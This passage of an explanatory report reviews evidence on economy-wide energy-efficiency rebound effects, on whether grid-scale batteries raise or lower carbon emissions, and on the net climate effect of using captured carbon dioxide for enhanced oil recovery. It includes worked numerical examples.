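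The most important assumption is how easily firms can use energy in place of workers, machines and materials. The easier this is, the larger the rebound, as in Saunders's growth models. Brockway and colleagues report that the evidence on these elasticities of substitution is contradictory, and that modellers' choices are only loosely based on it. Nearly all the models also assume that improving efficiency costs nothing, which usually makes the estimated rebound larger.

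The rebound in carbon emissions can also differ from the rebound in energy use. One model that Brockway and colleagues reviewed covered household efficiency in a Nordic country with very clean electricity. The energy rebound was about 40%, but the carbon rebound was over 100%. Saving clean electricity avoids almost no emissions, so even a small increase in fossil fuel use elsewhere can raise total emissions.

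### Reading the "more than half" result

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of economy-wide rebound and concluded that it may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. The 21 studies that used general equilibrium models averaged a rebound of 58%, and 13 of them found a rebound of around 50% or more. The other 12 used a variety of methods and averaged 71%. In *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, Brockway and Sorrell count six studies with a rebound of 100% or more.

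The second group's average of 71% is less reliable than it looks. It includes a study of 55 countries that found a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. The average can be reproduced only with the short-run figure, and using the long-run figure lowers it to about 60%. According to the review, 10 of the 12 studies found rebounds of around 50% or more, but its table lists three with main estimates of 40% or less. Another study in the average estimated rebounds of −2,716% in Brazil and 636% in Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues themselves call implausible.

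Rebound estimates can depend more on the method than on the country. In an earlier study, Brockway and other colleagues estimated the rebound between 1980 and 2010 in two ways. The first method, which fitted an equation for how each economy turns capital, labour and energy into output, gave 13% for both the United States and the United Kingdom and 208% for China. The second, growth accounting, gave 40%, 54% and 77% respectively.

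Growth accounting compares the energy saved by a fall in energy use per unit of output with the energy used by the growth that technical progress causes. Suppose an economy grows by 3% while its energy use per unit of output falls by 2%, and technical progress accounts for a third of the growth. The output added by technical progress uses about half the energy that the 2% fall saves, so the estimated rebound is just under 50%. The method is weak because energy use per unit of output already reflects how people responded to efficiency gains, and it also changes when an economy shifts from steelmaking to banking. Brockway and colleagues think this method almost certainly underestimates the rebound.

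They give more weight to a 2009 study by Terry Barker and colleagues, who modelled the efficiency policies in the International Energy Agency's 2006 *World Energy Outlook*. The model divided the whole world into 20 regions, so it also counted energy use that moved abroad. It used relationships estimated from past data and included the cost of the policies, which most of the other models ignored. The estimated rebound by 2030 was 52%.

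By contrast, the agency assumed a rebound of only 10% in its 2012 edition. Brockway and colleagues examined four climate models used by the IPCC and four energy models used by the agency, the US government and oil companies, and found that most left out many of the ways that rebound occurs. This matters because many published scenarios depend on efficiency improving much faster than before. On average, energy use per unit of output falls by 2.5% a year in these scenarios during the 2020s, compared with 1.2% a year since 1971. If rebound cancels about half of the expected savings, those scenarios will need more clean energy than they show.

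"More than half" is a reasonable summary of the studies, but it averages very different estimates. Many of them depend on the same uncertain assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 33 independent measurements would be.

### How time-series studies find a rebound near 100%

Some economists have tried to avoid these assumptions by estimating the rebound directly from national statistics. *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2019) uses American data on energy use, energy prices and GDP.

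A vector autoregression predicts each of these series from the recent past of all three. The predictions are never exactly right. In some months, for example, Americans use less energy than predicted. The economists treat these errors as mixtures of three independent "shocks", one each to energy use, prices and GDP.

They then separate the shocks, mainly with independent component analysis, which is like picking out three voices using three microphones that each recorded all of them. A computer searches for the combinations of errors that are as unrelated to each other as possible. This works only if at most one shock follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, because mixtures of normal shocks look the same however they are combined.

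The calculation doesn't identify what caused each shock. Bruns and colleagues pick the one with the largest immediate effect on energy use and call it an efficiency shock, since neither GDP nor prices explain it. They treat the immediate fall in energy use as the expected saving. If energy use falls by 1% at first and is still 0.5% lower four years later, the rebound is 50%.

In the American data, almost none of the initial fall remained after four years. Santetti got similar results with a version that lets the relationships between the series change over time. The table shows the central estimates.

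| Years after the shock | Bruns and colleagues, monthly data, 1992–2016 | Bruns and colleagues, quarterly data, 1973–2016 | Santetti, monthly data, six dates between 1980 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 76–87% |
| 2 | 94% | 90% | 93–99% |
| 4 | 101% | 116% | 99–100% |

The quarterly estimates are less precise than the monthly ones. After four years, their margin of error runs from 81% to 138%.

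Berner and colleagues extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. They also added between 41 and 56 other economic series per country, such as exchange rates and unemployment, in case any of these affected energy use. They estimated that the rebound after two years was between 78% and 101%, and 100% was within the margin of error in every country.

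### Why the efficiency shock may not be efficiency

The main objection to these studies is that an unexplained fall in energy use can have many causes besides better technology. For example, people use less heating in a mild winter. When the weather returns to normal the next year, energy use recovers, and the method would record this as a rebound of 100%. Bruns and colleagues seasonally adjusted their data, but their model has no variable for unusual weather.

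Mistaking even part of a temporary fall in energy use for an efficiency gain would inflate the estimated rebound. Suppose energy use falls by 1%, with 0.8 points due to mild weather and 0.2 points due to better machines. If the true rebound for the machines is 20%, they still save 0.16 points four years later. The weather's effect is gone by then, so the method would report a rebound of 84%.

The size of the shocks makes such a mix-up likely. In the American monthly data, a typical efficiency shock cuts energy use by about 1.7%. In the study by Berner and colleagues, the cut is 3.4% in Germany and 5.3% in France. These changes happen within a single month, whereas the world's energy efficiency improved by only 1.8% in all of 2025. The shocks also go in both directions, so if they were all changes in technology, French technology would regularly have to become several per cent less efficient.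 Most of the shocks are much more plausibly temporary changes in energy use.

Defenders of the method can point out that the savings take a couple of years to fade, while the effect of a mild month should disappear much faster. The results also hold up when the economists separate the shocks in different ways or add more data. But all these versions attribute the part of energy use that nothing else explains to efficiency, so their agreement doesn't show that efficiency is the cause.

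Santetti's estimates are also weak evidence about whether energy savings last, because his method makes permanent savings look temporary. Before estimating the model, he removed the long-run trend from energy use with a filter that normally compares each value with a prediction from data about two years older. If a better technology permanently cut energy use by 1%, the prediction would include the cut after about two years, and the saving would seem to vanish. That may be why his monthly estimates of rebound after five years are so uniform, at 99.5% to 100% for all six dates.

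The economists acknowledge other limits. They cannot detect rebound that happens at the same time as the efficiency improvement, as when a carmaker puts a more efficient engine straight into a heavier car. If the true rebound is 50% and half of that happens immediately, Bruns and colleagues would measure 33%. They also miss efficiency gains that come from the same inventions as gains in labour productivity. In the European data, Berner and colleagues could not rule out that more than one of the shocks was normally distributed, although they note that such tests work poorly with only 141 months of data.

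Other evidence for a very large rebound is suggestive. The economist Arthur van Benthem found that growth in developing countries now takes as much energy as it once did in industrialised ones, even though individual technologies are far more efficient. People there may be using more energy because efficiency made using it cheaper. But they may also be using it to make goods for export to rich countries, or to run cars and air conditioners that did not exist when rich countries had similar incomes.

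### Research on efficiency in general equilibrium

Theory can at least identify the possible sources of a large rebound. *The Energy Efficiency Rebound Effect in General Equilibrium* lists four channels besides the direct response: shifts towards different goods, lower energy prices, changes in how much people work, and economic growth.

Lemoine (2020), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, analyzed how such effects combine when many industries interact, and found that backfire is possible even where firms can't easily replace other inputs with energy, especially if the improvement is in an energy-intensive industry. Using cost shares and elasticities in line with American data, Lemoine estimated a rebound of only 38%, although Bruns and colleagues had interpreted an earlier version of the analysis as showing that backfire is likely.

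That average combines a rebound of 28% for improvements outside the energy sector with one of 80% for improvements within it. A refinery or power station that wastes less energy makes energy cheaper for everyone, whereas a more efficient bakery mainly makes bread cheaper. A government that wants to save energy should therefore expect larger savings from research on ovens than from research on refineries. Lemoine holds total capital fixed, which makes the rebound smaller than it would be in a growing economy.

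In *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, Casey argues that to limit total energy use over time, a government should tax energy and use research policy to favour output-raising technology over energy-saving technology. The tax already gives firms a reason to save energy, so they will do some efficiency research without further help. Subsidising efficiency research without taxing energy would leave energy cheap and encourage a rebound.

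This doesn't contradict Acemoglu and colleagues' argument for subsidising clean research, because Casey's limit applies to energy use, whether that energy comes from wind or coal. But it weakens the case for subsidising grey research in countries that already tax energy heavily.

### What would settle the gap

A direct rebound of 10% and an economy-wide rebound of 50% can both be right because they measure different things. Santetti describes a model of Austrian households in which the total rebound was 65%. The direct part was only 8% to 12%, and the rest came from indirect effects.

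The better-understood parts of the rebound add up to roughly half of the expected saving. Suppose drivers lose 15% of the expected saving by driving more and another 10% by spending the money they save on other things that take energy to make. If lower oil prices then offset 30% of the remaining 75%, as in the example in the section on partial improvements, 52.5% of the expected saving is left, so the total rebound is 47.5%. The parts come from different studies, so this is only a rough check, but it agrees with Barker's estimate and with the average of the simulations.

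For the rebound to reach 100%, something else must cancel the other half of the energy savings, and ordinary economic growth is probably too small to do so. In the earlier example from Saunders's growth model, growth added only about 5 percentage points to the rebound. Investment could increase this somewhat. The rest would have to come from firms replacing other inputs with energy, or from new uses like those Jevons described for steam. Economists have measured these parts of the rebound least.

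*A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications* (Borenstein, 2013) argues that disagreement about the size of rebound effects comes as much from the lack of a common framework as from different estimates. Researchers could at least make sure they are measuring the same thing by stating whether an improvement is free, whether it changes the product in other ways, and whether they count energy use in one country or worldwide.

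The time-series method would be fairly easy to test. Economists could create artificial data with a known rebound of 20%, add realistic weather changes, and see whether the method gives an estimate near 20% or near 100%. They could also compare the efficiency shocks they have already found with temperature records and with the dates when new technologies or standards came into use. If the shocks mostly follow the weather, the estimates near 100% would lose most of their value as evidence.

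A better study would start from efficiency improvements that engineers have measured, as Knittel did for cars, instead of from unexplained changes in energy use. Ideally, the improvement would reach some regions or industries earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their demand for energy. Researchers could then follow total energy use in the early and late groups for a decade, including the energy used to make goods each group buys from elsewhere. They would have to estimate the effect on world fuel prices separately, because it reaches both groups and would not show up in the comparison.

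## Whether grid batteries raise or lower emissions

A battery can raise emissions as soon as it joins the grid, even if nobody uses more electricity, whereas a more efficient engine can raise them only by changing how people use energy.

Some researchers argue that a storage plant has no fixed effect on emissions. Zhang and He (2026), in *Cycle-resolved explainability of energy storage impacts on whole-system cost and emissions*, write that storage is "not intrinsically" good for emissions, because the result depends on when and where it runs, what charges it and what it replaces. On this view, a battery is clean, grey or dirty only in relation to a particular grid and year. Batteries are a good test of this idea because, apart from the emissions from making them, they affect emissions only through other power plants.

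### Charging, discharging and marginal emissions

Storage owners earn much of their money by arbitrage, which means buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Some of the electricity is lost in storage, and the share that comes back out is called the round-trip efficiency. At 80% efficiency, a plant must take in 1.25 megawatt-hours to deliver one. Round-trip efficiency is about 90% for lithium-ion batteries and about 75% for pumped hydro, which pumps water uphill and later releases it through turbines.

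Charging a grid battery adds to demand, so some power plant has to produce more. Marginal emissions are the emissions of the plants that respond to a small change in demand at a given hour, and they can differ greatly from the grid's average. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear power and half from coal plants that emit 950 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The average is 475 kilograms per megawatt-hour. If the nuclear plants already run at full power, an extra megawatt-hour comes from coal and emits 950 kilograms.

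Arciniegas and Hittinger, in *Tradeoffs between revenue and emissions in energy storage operation*, describe the usual way to estimate marginal emissions in the United States. Researchers add up the hourly output and emissions of all the large fossil plants in a region, then calculate how much emissions rise with output. If emissions typically rise by 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide when output rises by 100 megawatt-hours, marginal emissions are 600 kilograms per megawatt-hour.

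For each megawatt-hour that a storage plant delivers, the change in emissions is

(marginal emissions while charging ÷ round-trip efficiency) − marginal emissions while discharging

The table applies this to three cases, assuming an efficiency of 80%. Hittinger's talk *What happens to electricity system emissions when we add energy storage?* gives the American average emissions used here, which are 950 kilograms per megawatt-hour for coal and 500 for gas.

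| Source of charging power | Plant that produces less later | Emissions from charging (kg) | Emissions avoided (kg) | Net change (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | Gas plant | 1,188 | 500 | +688 |
| Gas plant | The same gas plant | 625 | 500 | +125 |
| Solar power that would go to waste | Gas plant | 0 | 500 | −500 |

If the same plant is marginal when a battery charges and when it discharges, the whole increase in emissions comes from electricity lost in storage. To make up for the losses, the charging power has to be at least 20% cleaner than the power it replaces.

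Charging batteries from solar panels doesn't lower emissions if the grid would have used the solar power anyway. In Hittinger's example, a solar farm produces 100 megawatt-hours at noon. If the electricity goes straight to the grid, it replaces power that emits 500 kilograms per megawatt-hour and saves 50 tonnes. If it goes into storage until 5 p.m., only 80 megawatt-hours come out. That replaces slightly dirtier power, at 550 kilograms per megawatt-hour, but saves only 44 tonnes. Storage would have lowered emissions if the grid operator would otherwise have switched the panels off for lack of demand, which engineers call curtailment.

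Few batteries charge entirely from power that would otherwise go to waste, but a battery can avoid raising emissions without doing so. A battery that replaces gas power would leave emissions unchanged if 20% of its charging power came from curtailed wind or solar and the rest from gas. If the rest came from coal, the curtailed share would need to be about 58%. Hittinger's rough calculations for American grids with little coal put the break-even share at about 5%, presumably because gas plants that run when demand is low are more efficient than those that run only at peaks.

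### Estimates from American grids

Eric Hittinger and Inês Azevedo published the best-known estimate in 2015. They used data from 2009 to 2011 to simulate a storage plant at 20 places across the United States. They calculated when the plant would charge and discharge to earn the most money, then applied the marginal emissions for those hours. The plant added an average of 260 kilograms of carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour it delivered, according to *Researchers release findings on energy storage* (2015), a statement from Hittinger's university, RIT. It usually charged at night from coal and replaced gas in the afternoon. The average increase is well below the 688 kilograms in the table, which makes sense if coal and gas plants both respond to demand in many hours.

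Wind farms did little to charge the simulated storage plant. Scientific American's *Study Indicates Bulk Energy Storage Would Increase Total U.S. Electricity System Emissions* explains that wind costs almost nothing to harvest, so a wind farm nearly always produces as much as it can. When a battery starts charging, a coal plant can burn more coal, but a wind farm usually can't increase its output.

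*The private and social economics of bulk electricity storage* (Carson and Novan, 2013) found a similar effect in Texas. For each megawatt-hour stored, arbitrage there raised carbon dioxide emissions by an average of 0.19 tons and sulphur dioxide emissions by 1.89 pounds, but lowered nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.15 pounds. The extra sulphur dioxide is consistent with a shift from gas to coal, which contains much more sulphur.

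Other regions can have the opposite result. In *How does new energy storage affect the operation and revenue*, Goteti, Hittinger and colleagues used 2016 data to estimate which types of plant respond to demand in each region. At noon on a typical summer day in the Midwest, an extra megawatt-hour was about 60% likely to come from coal and 40% from gas. They found that new storage would increase coal generation and reduce gas generation in the West and Midwest, but do the reverse in New England and California.

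These results support the view that the grid determines the effect, though several of the studies share authors and methods. They also assume that the storage plant is too small to change prices and that its owner knows future prices. Marginal emissions estimated from past data can't show what will happen after the mix of power plants or fuel prices change.

### When storage starts to lower emissions

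Craig, Jaramillo and Hodge (2018, *Carbon dioxide emissions effects of grid-scale electricity storage*) simulated the Texas grid as it became cleaner. They used one model to choose which plants to build every five years up to 2045, under a target of cutting emissions by 50% or 70% by 2050. They then used a second model to simulate the grid hour by hour, with and without 500 megawatts of storage.

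Storage raised emissions in 2015 but lowered them in 2025, 2035 and 2045 under both targets. The reductions came mostly from storage helping gas plants replace coal plants, rather than from wind and solar. The hourly model represented the emissions limit as a carbon price, which made coal more expensive to run. That price reached $13 a ton under the weaker target and $43 under the stronger one.

Without the carbon price, storage kept raising emissions in 2025 and 2035, even though the grid had cleaner plants. Storage lowered emissions only in 2045 under the stronger target, when coal had almost disappeared and wind and solar supplied about a third of the electricity. Texas has no carbon price, so these results probably reflect what has happened there better than the main result does.

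A carbon price can change the effect of storage so much in Texas because the state has both coal and gas plants. *The role of energy storage in deep decarbonization of electricity production* (2019) estimates that a high carbon tax could have cut Texas's emissions by 24% in 2012 just by changing which existing plants ran. In California, whose fossil plants all have similar emissions, the figure was 0.2%. There, the effect of storage depends more on how much electricity it loses and how much solar power it keeps from being wasted.

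Storage may also reduce emissions most in the middle of the transition. Under the stronger target, its emissions savings in Texas were 75% to 85% smaller in 2045 than in 2035, because hardly any coal was left to replace.

### What companies build in response

Most of these studies add storage to a fixed set of power plants. But storage also changes prices, and therefore which plants companies build and close. A small change in those decisions could outweigh the emissions from arbitrage. A review by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, reports an estimate by Hittinger and others for a 25-megawatt storage plant. Depending on where the storage was and how it ran, offsetting the emissions it caused would take between 0.03 and 4 megawatts of new wind power, or between 0.24 and 17 megawatts of new solar.

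Linn and Shih (2016) found in *Does Electricity Storage Innovation Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* that the effect of cheaper storage depends on how renewable and fossil generators respond to prices. In typical American conditions at the time, cheaper storage was more likely to cut emissions if investment in wind responded to electricity prices, and less likely if investment in solar did.

The likely reason is that storage raises electricity prices when it charges and lowers them when it discharges. Charging at night raises wind farms' earnings, so companies build more of them, while discharging on hot afternoons lowers solar farms' earnings. This pattern can reverse once a region has so much solar power that electricity is cheapest at midday. Batteries then charge while the panels are producing, which raises the price solar farms receive.

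Linn and Shih concluded that subsidies for building storage, or for research that makes it cheaper, could raise or lower emissions in the medium run. A carbon price makes a reduction more likely.

*Emissions Impacts of Future Battery Storage Deployment on Regional Power Systems*, by Bistline and Young of EPRI, models how batteries affect both long-run investment and dispatch, meaning which existing plants run each hour. The effects on investment were larger. Batteries could raise or lower emissions, but were more likely to lower them where wind and solar were cheap compared with gas. Bistline told pv magazine (*The ambiguous impact of battery storage on emissions*, 2020) that earlier research probably understated the reductions because it left out investment.

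This is a serious objection to the estimates based only on arbitrage, but investment doesn't always favour clean plants. Goteti and colleagues also simulated which plants would close after storage arrived. In the Midwest and New York, the coal and nuclear plants that stayed open gained the most income, because they work best at a steady output and storage added demand at night. Gas turbines that run at peak times lost the most. Storage can therefore help keep coal plants in business in those regions, whereas in California solar farms gained the most.

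### Why a more efficient battery can raise emissions more

Better efficiency can reduce emissions by cutting the electricity that storage wastes. *The Unintended Carbon Impacts of Large-Scale Electricity Storage* (Dupont, Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also raise emissions, because it makes more trades profitable.

Suppose coal power costs €80 per megawatt-hour at night and gas power costs €100 in the evening. A battery with an efficiency of 75% needs 1.33 megawatt-hours of charge to deliver one. That charge costs about €107, so the owner leaves the battery idle. At an efficiency of 90%, the charge costs only about €89, and the owner makes a profit of about €11 by running the battery. Coal power then replaces gas power, which adds about 556 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour delivered, based on the emissions figures used earlier.

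If coal power costs only €60, both batteries make the trade. The less efficient one adds about 767 kilograms of emissions and the more efficient one 556, so efficiency now reduces the harm. The result is closely related to the rebound effect, since greater efficiency saves energy on each trade but causes more trades.

Dupont and colleagues tested this with data from the Dutch electricity market. In 2019, every type of storage they simulated lowered emissions, and more efficient types lowered them more. In 2022, when gas power was consistently more expensive than coal power, some types raised emissions. Hydrogen storage, which returns only 37.5% of the electricity it takes in, lowered emissions the most that year. It would usually have lost money by storing coal power to replace gas power, so it mainly charged when electricity was very cheap, for instance when wind or solar power would otherwise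 have gone to waste.

Inefficient storage can still raise emissions, though. The worst hydrogen trade in 2022 added 1,961 kilograms of emissions per megawatt-hour, nearly three times what the dirtiest Dutch power plant emits. The types of storage also differed in how fast they could charge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of efficiency. Arciniegas and Hittinger changed only the efficiency of a simulated American storage plant, from 75% to 85%, and found that emissions fell in every region. A more efficient battery probably lowers emissions in most places, but this depends on which trades it makes possible.

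The Dutch simulations also suggest that batteries don't always cut emissions more as renewable energy grows. Adding wind power first increased the emissions savings from batteries and then reduced those savings. Wind lowers the need for fossil power at all hours, which eventually leaves batteries with too few chances to discharge. Solar power comes in the middle of the day, so batteries can still charge then and replace fossil power in the evening.

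A carbon price on power plants makes polluting trades less profitable and clean ones more profitable. In the simulations, storage owners' profits began to rise steadily once the price passed about €10 a ton in 2019 and €150 in 2022. Actual European prices averaged €26 and €81, high enough to steer storage well in 2019 but not in 2022. However, the Netherlands belongs to the European emissions trading system, which caps total emissions from power plants. While that cap is binding, the simulations describe emissions from Dutch power plants better than Europe's total emissions.

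### California's storage subsidy

California's Self-Generation Incentive Program pays homes and businesses part of the cost of a battery. The state hoped this would reduce emissions, but at first the batteries raised them. Owners used their batteries to lower their electricity bills, and the prices they paid for power didn't closely follow marginal emissions on the grid.

The California Public Utilities Commission revised the rules and tied the subsidy to a signal showing when the grid's marginal emissions were high or low. WattTime, a non-profit that calculates marginal emissions, reports results from an evaluation that the consultancy Verdant carried out for the commission. In 2018, the batteries added 6.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of capacity. By 2022, the end of the period Verdant studied, they saved 9.8 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

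The new rules probably caused part of the improvement. But solar power in California also grew during those years, which made midday charging cleaner, and a simple comparison of 2018 with 2022 can't separate the two causes. WattTime also has an interest in the result, because it supplies this kind of signal.

Other evidence suggests that an emissions signal can work without costing owners much. Arciniegas and Hittinger simulated a 100-megawatt-hour storage plant in 22 American regions, using 2014 prices. They scheduled the plant as if each tonne of carbon dioxide cost $36, although nobody charged its owner that price. In California, this cut the emissions the plant caused by 70%, and its owner lost about $20,000 a year out of more than $1 million. In Texas, the cut was 30% and the loss was $85,000, or 11% of revenue. In many regions, owners could cut these emissions by 25% to 50% by giving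 up 1% to 5% of their revenue.

The first changes to a battery's schedule cost its owner little because many trades earn little but cause a lot of emissions. A modest change achieves much of the emissions benefit. Azevedo said in 2015 that a storage plant run to minimise emissions would lose money, which may be true of a plant that ignores prices completely. Real owners would do somewhat worse than the simulated owner, which knew every future price.

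### Recent evidence from California, Texas, Britain and China

*Charging Up* (Robertson, Mirzapour and Palmer, 2025) reports that California had more than 10 gigawatts of batteries in 2024. The batteries first earned most of their money by helping to keep the grid stable, but that market was only a few hundred megawatts and quickly filled up. They therefore have to rely more on arbitrage, which in a state with so much solar power often means charging at midday.

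That should lower emissions, but not every study of California finds that it does. *Private and External Costs and Benefits of Replacing High-Emitting Peaker Plants* (2023) compares batteries with the gas plants that run only when demand is highest. Replacing the gas plants raised total emissions in every case, partly because making the batteries caused emissions and partly because charging them caused more emissions elsewhere than discharging saved. The calculation used the grid mix of the time, so it may overstate emissions from batteries that charge from today's larger midday surplus.

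Some operators now use real-time emissions forecasts to try to charge their batteries in cleaner hours. WattTime's *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) describes companies that do this and assesses one large Californian battery that Amazon helped bring about.

In Texas, too, batteries have nearly filled the market for services that keep the grid stable, which may be good for emissions. Part of that market pays plants to hold capacity in reserve in case demand rises or another plant fails. In the 2015 simulation by Craig and colleagues, storage that supplied reserves raised emissions more than ten times as much as storage that only traded electricity (arbitrage), because coal plants no longer had to hold back capacity and could generate more. Robertson and colleagues likewise warn that batteries in these markets may raise emissions until a grid has enough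 renewable energy. If falling prices for reserves push Texan batteries towards arbitrage, the harm should shrink, though arbitrage also raised emissions slightly in the simulation.

Batteries can lower emissions over a year even when some of their cycles of charging and discharging raise them. Zhang and He simulated the British grid of 2023 and calculated the effect of each cycle. When the model minimised costs, batteries lowered emissions by an average of only 20 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and 42% of their cycles saved money but raised emissions. Storage that could hold electricity for longer than a day lowered emissions by 290 kilograms per megawatt-hour, even though it was less efficient, because it could charge during long periods of surplus clean power.

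When the model minimised emissions instead of costs, batteries saved 190 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The cost saving fell from about £26 to £16, so each extra tonne of carbon dioxide avoided cost about £60. Cleaner power plants brought a similar improvement without reducing the cost saving. On the grid planned for 2030, the number of battery cycles that lowered both costs and emissions doubled from 202 to 405, even when the model minimised only costs.

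For coal-heavy grids, much of the evidence still comes from models. *Heterogeneous effects of battery storage deployment strategies on decarbonization* (2023) compares three ways of adding batteries to China's provincial grids between 2025 and 2050. Total emissions were lowest when batteries could charge only from renewable power.

This differs from Hittinger's example, in which storing solar power raised emissions, because his solar farm already existed and storage only changed when its power reached the grid. In the Chinese model, requiring batteries to charge only from renewables led to more wind and solar farms and fewer coal plants. Such a rule could therefore do little to cut China's emissions in its first year but cut them a lot over 25 years, provided that companies build the extra farms.

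## Whether carbon capture used to extract oil lowers emissions

When an oil company pumps captured carbon dioxide into an old field to extract more oil, the effect on emissions depends largely on how much oil other companies leave in the ground as a result. Similarly, the effect of a grid battery depends on which power plants run more or less because of it.

Enhanced oil recovery means injecting carbon dioxide into an oil field to extract more oil. Part of the carbon dioxide stays underground. The IEA's *Storing CO2 through Enhanced Oil Recovery* (2015) counted more than 140 such projects, nearly all in the United States. Together they produced about 300,000 barrels a day, or 0.35% of the oil the world used.

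### From the smokestack or the air to the oil field

A typical capture plant at a power station passes the exhaust through a liquid that binds carbon dioxide. It then heats the liquid to release the gas and compresses the gas for a pipeline. These steps take energy, so a coal plant with capture burns more coal for each kilowatt-hour it sells. Direct air capture uses fans to draw in ordinary air and removes carbon dioxide from it. Coal exhaust is roughly 12% carbon dioxide and air only about 0.04%, so an air-capture plant must process around 300 times as much gas per tonne, which makes it much more expensive.

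Oil first flows out of a new field under natural pressure. When the pressure drops, the operator usually injects water to push out more. Injecting carbon dioxide is the third stage. At high enough pressure, the gas mixes with the oil left in the rock, helps it flow and weakens the capillary forces that hold it in the pores. American experience suggests that this recovers another 5% to 15% of the oil the field originally held. The gas flows more easily than oil and tends to go straight to the production wells, so operators often alternate it with water to spread it through the rock.

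Some of the injected carbon dioxide comes back up with the oil. Because the operator has paid for this gas, it separates it from the oil and injects it again, and a little more gets trapped underground each time. In 2012 the Weyburn-Midale project in Canada injected 13,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, half of it new and half recycled, and produced about 18,000 extra barrels of oil a day. The project therefore used about 0.36 tonnes of new carbon dioxide per extra barrel.

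Over a project's life, nearly every tonne of CO2 delivered ends up in the reservoir. It may not stay there, because much of the gas can still move when oil production ends, and an operator can pump it out to use in another part of the field. The IEA found that most projects did no dedicated monitoring to show that the gas stayed underground.

### The carbon in one barrel

In the IEA's example of ordinary practice, producing each extra barrel uses 300 kilograms of captured carbon dioxide, which stay underground. Operating the field emits about 70 kilograms, mostly from flaring, leaks and the electricity for recycling the gas. Burning the fuels made from the barrel emits about 430 kilograms, and transport and refining add about 40. Total emissions are therefore 540 kilograms per barrel, a net increase of 240 after subtracting the 300 stored.

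This assumes that the world burns one more barrel than it otherwise would. In fact, extra oil lowers the price slightly, so other producers pump less and buyers use more. The displacement share is the part of the new barrel that replaces other oil. For small changes,

displacement share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the supply elasticity measures how strongly other producers respond to the price. The elasticities used earlier for the price effect of efficiency gains, 1 for supply and 0.4 for demand, give a share of 71%. The IEA assumed that buyers respond less, with a demand elasticity of 0.1 in the short run and 0.2 in the long run, and its model of the oil market gave a share of about 80%. CATF (2019), an environmental group that favours carbon capture, puts the IEA's figure at 84%, which reproduces the agency's result for ordinary practice.

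An ordinary barrel that stays in the ground would have caused about 510 kilograms of emissions. The total change, in kilograms per new barrel, is

540 − credit for the injected gas − (510 × displacement share)

The credit depends on where the carbon dioxide came from. Gas from a smokestack would otherwise have entered the atmosphere, so the project gets credit for all 300 kilograms (ignoring the energy used to capture it). For gas from the air, the credit is slightly smaller (assumed to be 10% less in the table) because running the equipment causes emissions. For gas from a natural underground deposit, there is no credit because the gas would have stayed underground.

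| Source of the gas | No displacement | 50% | 84% | Full displacement | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokestack | +240 kg | −15 kg | −188 kg | −270 kg | 47% |
| Air | +270 kg | +15 kg | −158 kg | −240 kg | 53% |
| Natural deposit | +540 kg | +285 kg | +112 kg | +30 kg | None |

Extracting oil with captured carbon dioxide lowers emissions if each new barrel displaces roughly half a barrel or more of other oil. Using carbon dioxide from natural deposits raises emissions even if each new barrel displaces a full barrel, unless the displaced oil has unusually high emissions. Emissions from different crudes range from 450 to 820 kilograms per barrel. If each new barrel displaces 0.84 barrels, the displaced oil would have to emit more than about 640 kilograms per barrel for total emissions to fall. In 2015, most of the carbon dioxide that oil companies injected came from natural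 deposits.

The bottom row also applies if a company would otherwise have put the captured gas into plain storage, such as deep rock filled with salt water. Using the gas to extract oil then raises emissions by about 110 kilograms per barrel at the 84% share, even though the same project can lower emissions compared with no capture. The IEA says in a footnote that its comparison assumes plain storage as the alternative, but its published saving of 190 kilograms is correct only if the gas would otherwise have been emitted.

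Using more captured carbon dioxide per barrel also lowers emissions. In the IEA's examples, a barrel produced with 600 kilograms cuts emissions by about 30 kilograms even if it displaces no other oil, and one produced with 900 kilograms cuts them by about 310. But oil companies usually have to buy the carbon dioxide, so they try to use as little as possible.

### Why life-cycle studies disagree

A life-cycle study adds up emissions from every stage, from the source of the gas to the burning of the oil. Almutairi and Pierru, in *Mitigating Climate Change While Producing More Oil*, explain that such studies disagree partly because some attribute emissions from all the new oil to the project, while others assume that the new oil fully displaces other oil. Neither of these extremes, both shown in the table, is realistic for a world market in which buyers and producers respond to price.

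Paulina Jaramillo and colleagues reached one of the more pessimistic results in 2009. They calculated that a project would have to store 0.62 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel of oil to offset the emissions of the whole system, including the coal plant that supplied the gas. One large Texan field they studied stored only about 0.2 tonnes per barrel. They concluded that such projects would cause significant emissions unless the coal plant's electricity replaced other carbon-intensive power.

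Cooney and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Climate Benefits of CO2-Enhanced Oil Recovery Using Life Cycle Analysis*, assumed that electricity from the power plants supplying the CO2 replaced existing power, and credited the oil with the avoided emissions. With that credit, oil produced with power-plant CO2 had lower emissions than conventional crude, while oil produced with CO2 from natural deposits did not. Getting more oil from each tonne of CO2 lowers emissions per barrel if the CO2 comes from natural deposits, but raises them if it comes from a power plant, because each barrel is then credited with less displaced electricity.

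Suppose a new coal plant with carbon capture supplies one tonne of carbon dioxide for every megawatt-hour it sells. The 300 kilograms needed to extract one barrel of oil then come with 0.3 megawatt-hours of electricity. If this electricity replaces power from an ordinary coal plant, which emits 950 kilograms per megawatt-hour, the credit is 285 kilograms. If it replaces power from natural gas, at 500 kilograms per megawatt-hour, the credit is 150 kilograms. If it replaces wind power, there is no credit, and the project does no better than one that uses carbon dioxide from a natural deposit. The same is true of an old coal plant that would have closed without the income from selling its carbon dioxide. The electricity credit was easier to defend in 2009 or 2015 than it is on a grid where new power is mostly wind and solar.

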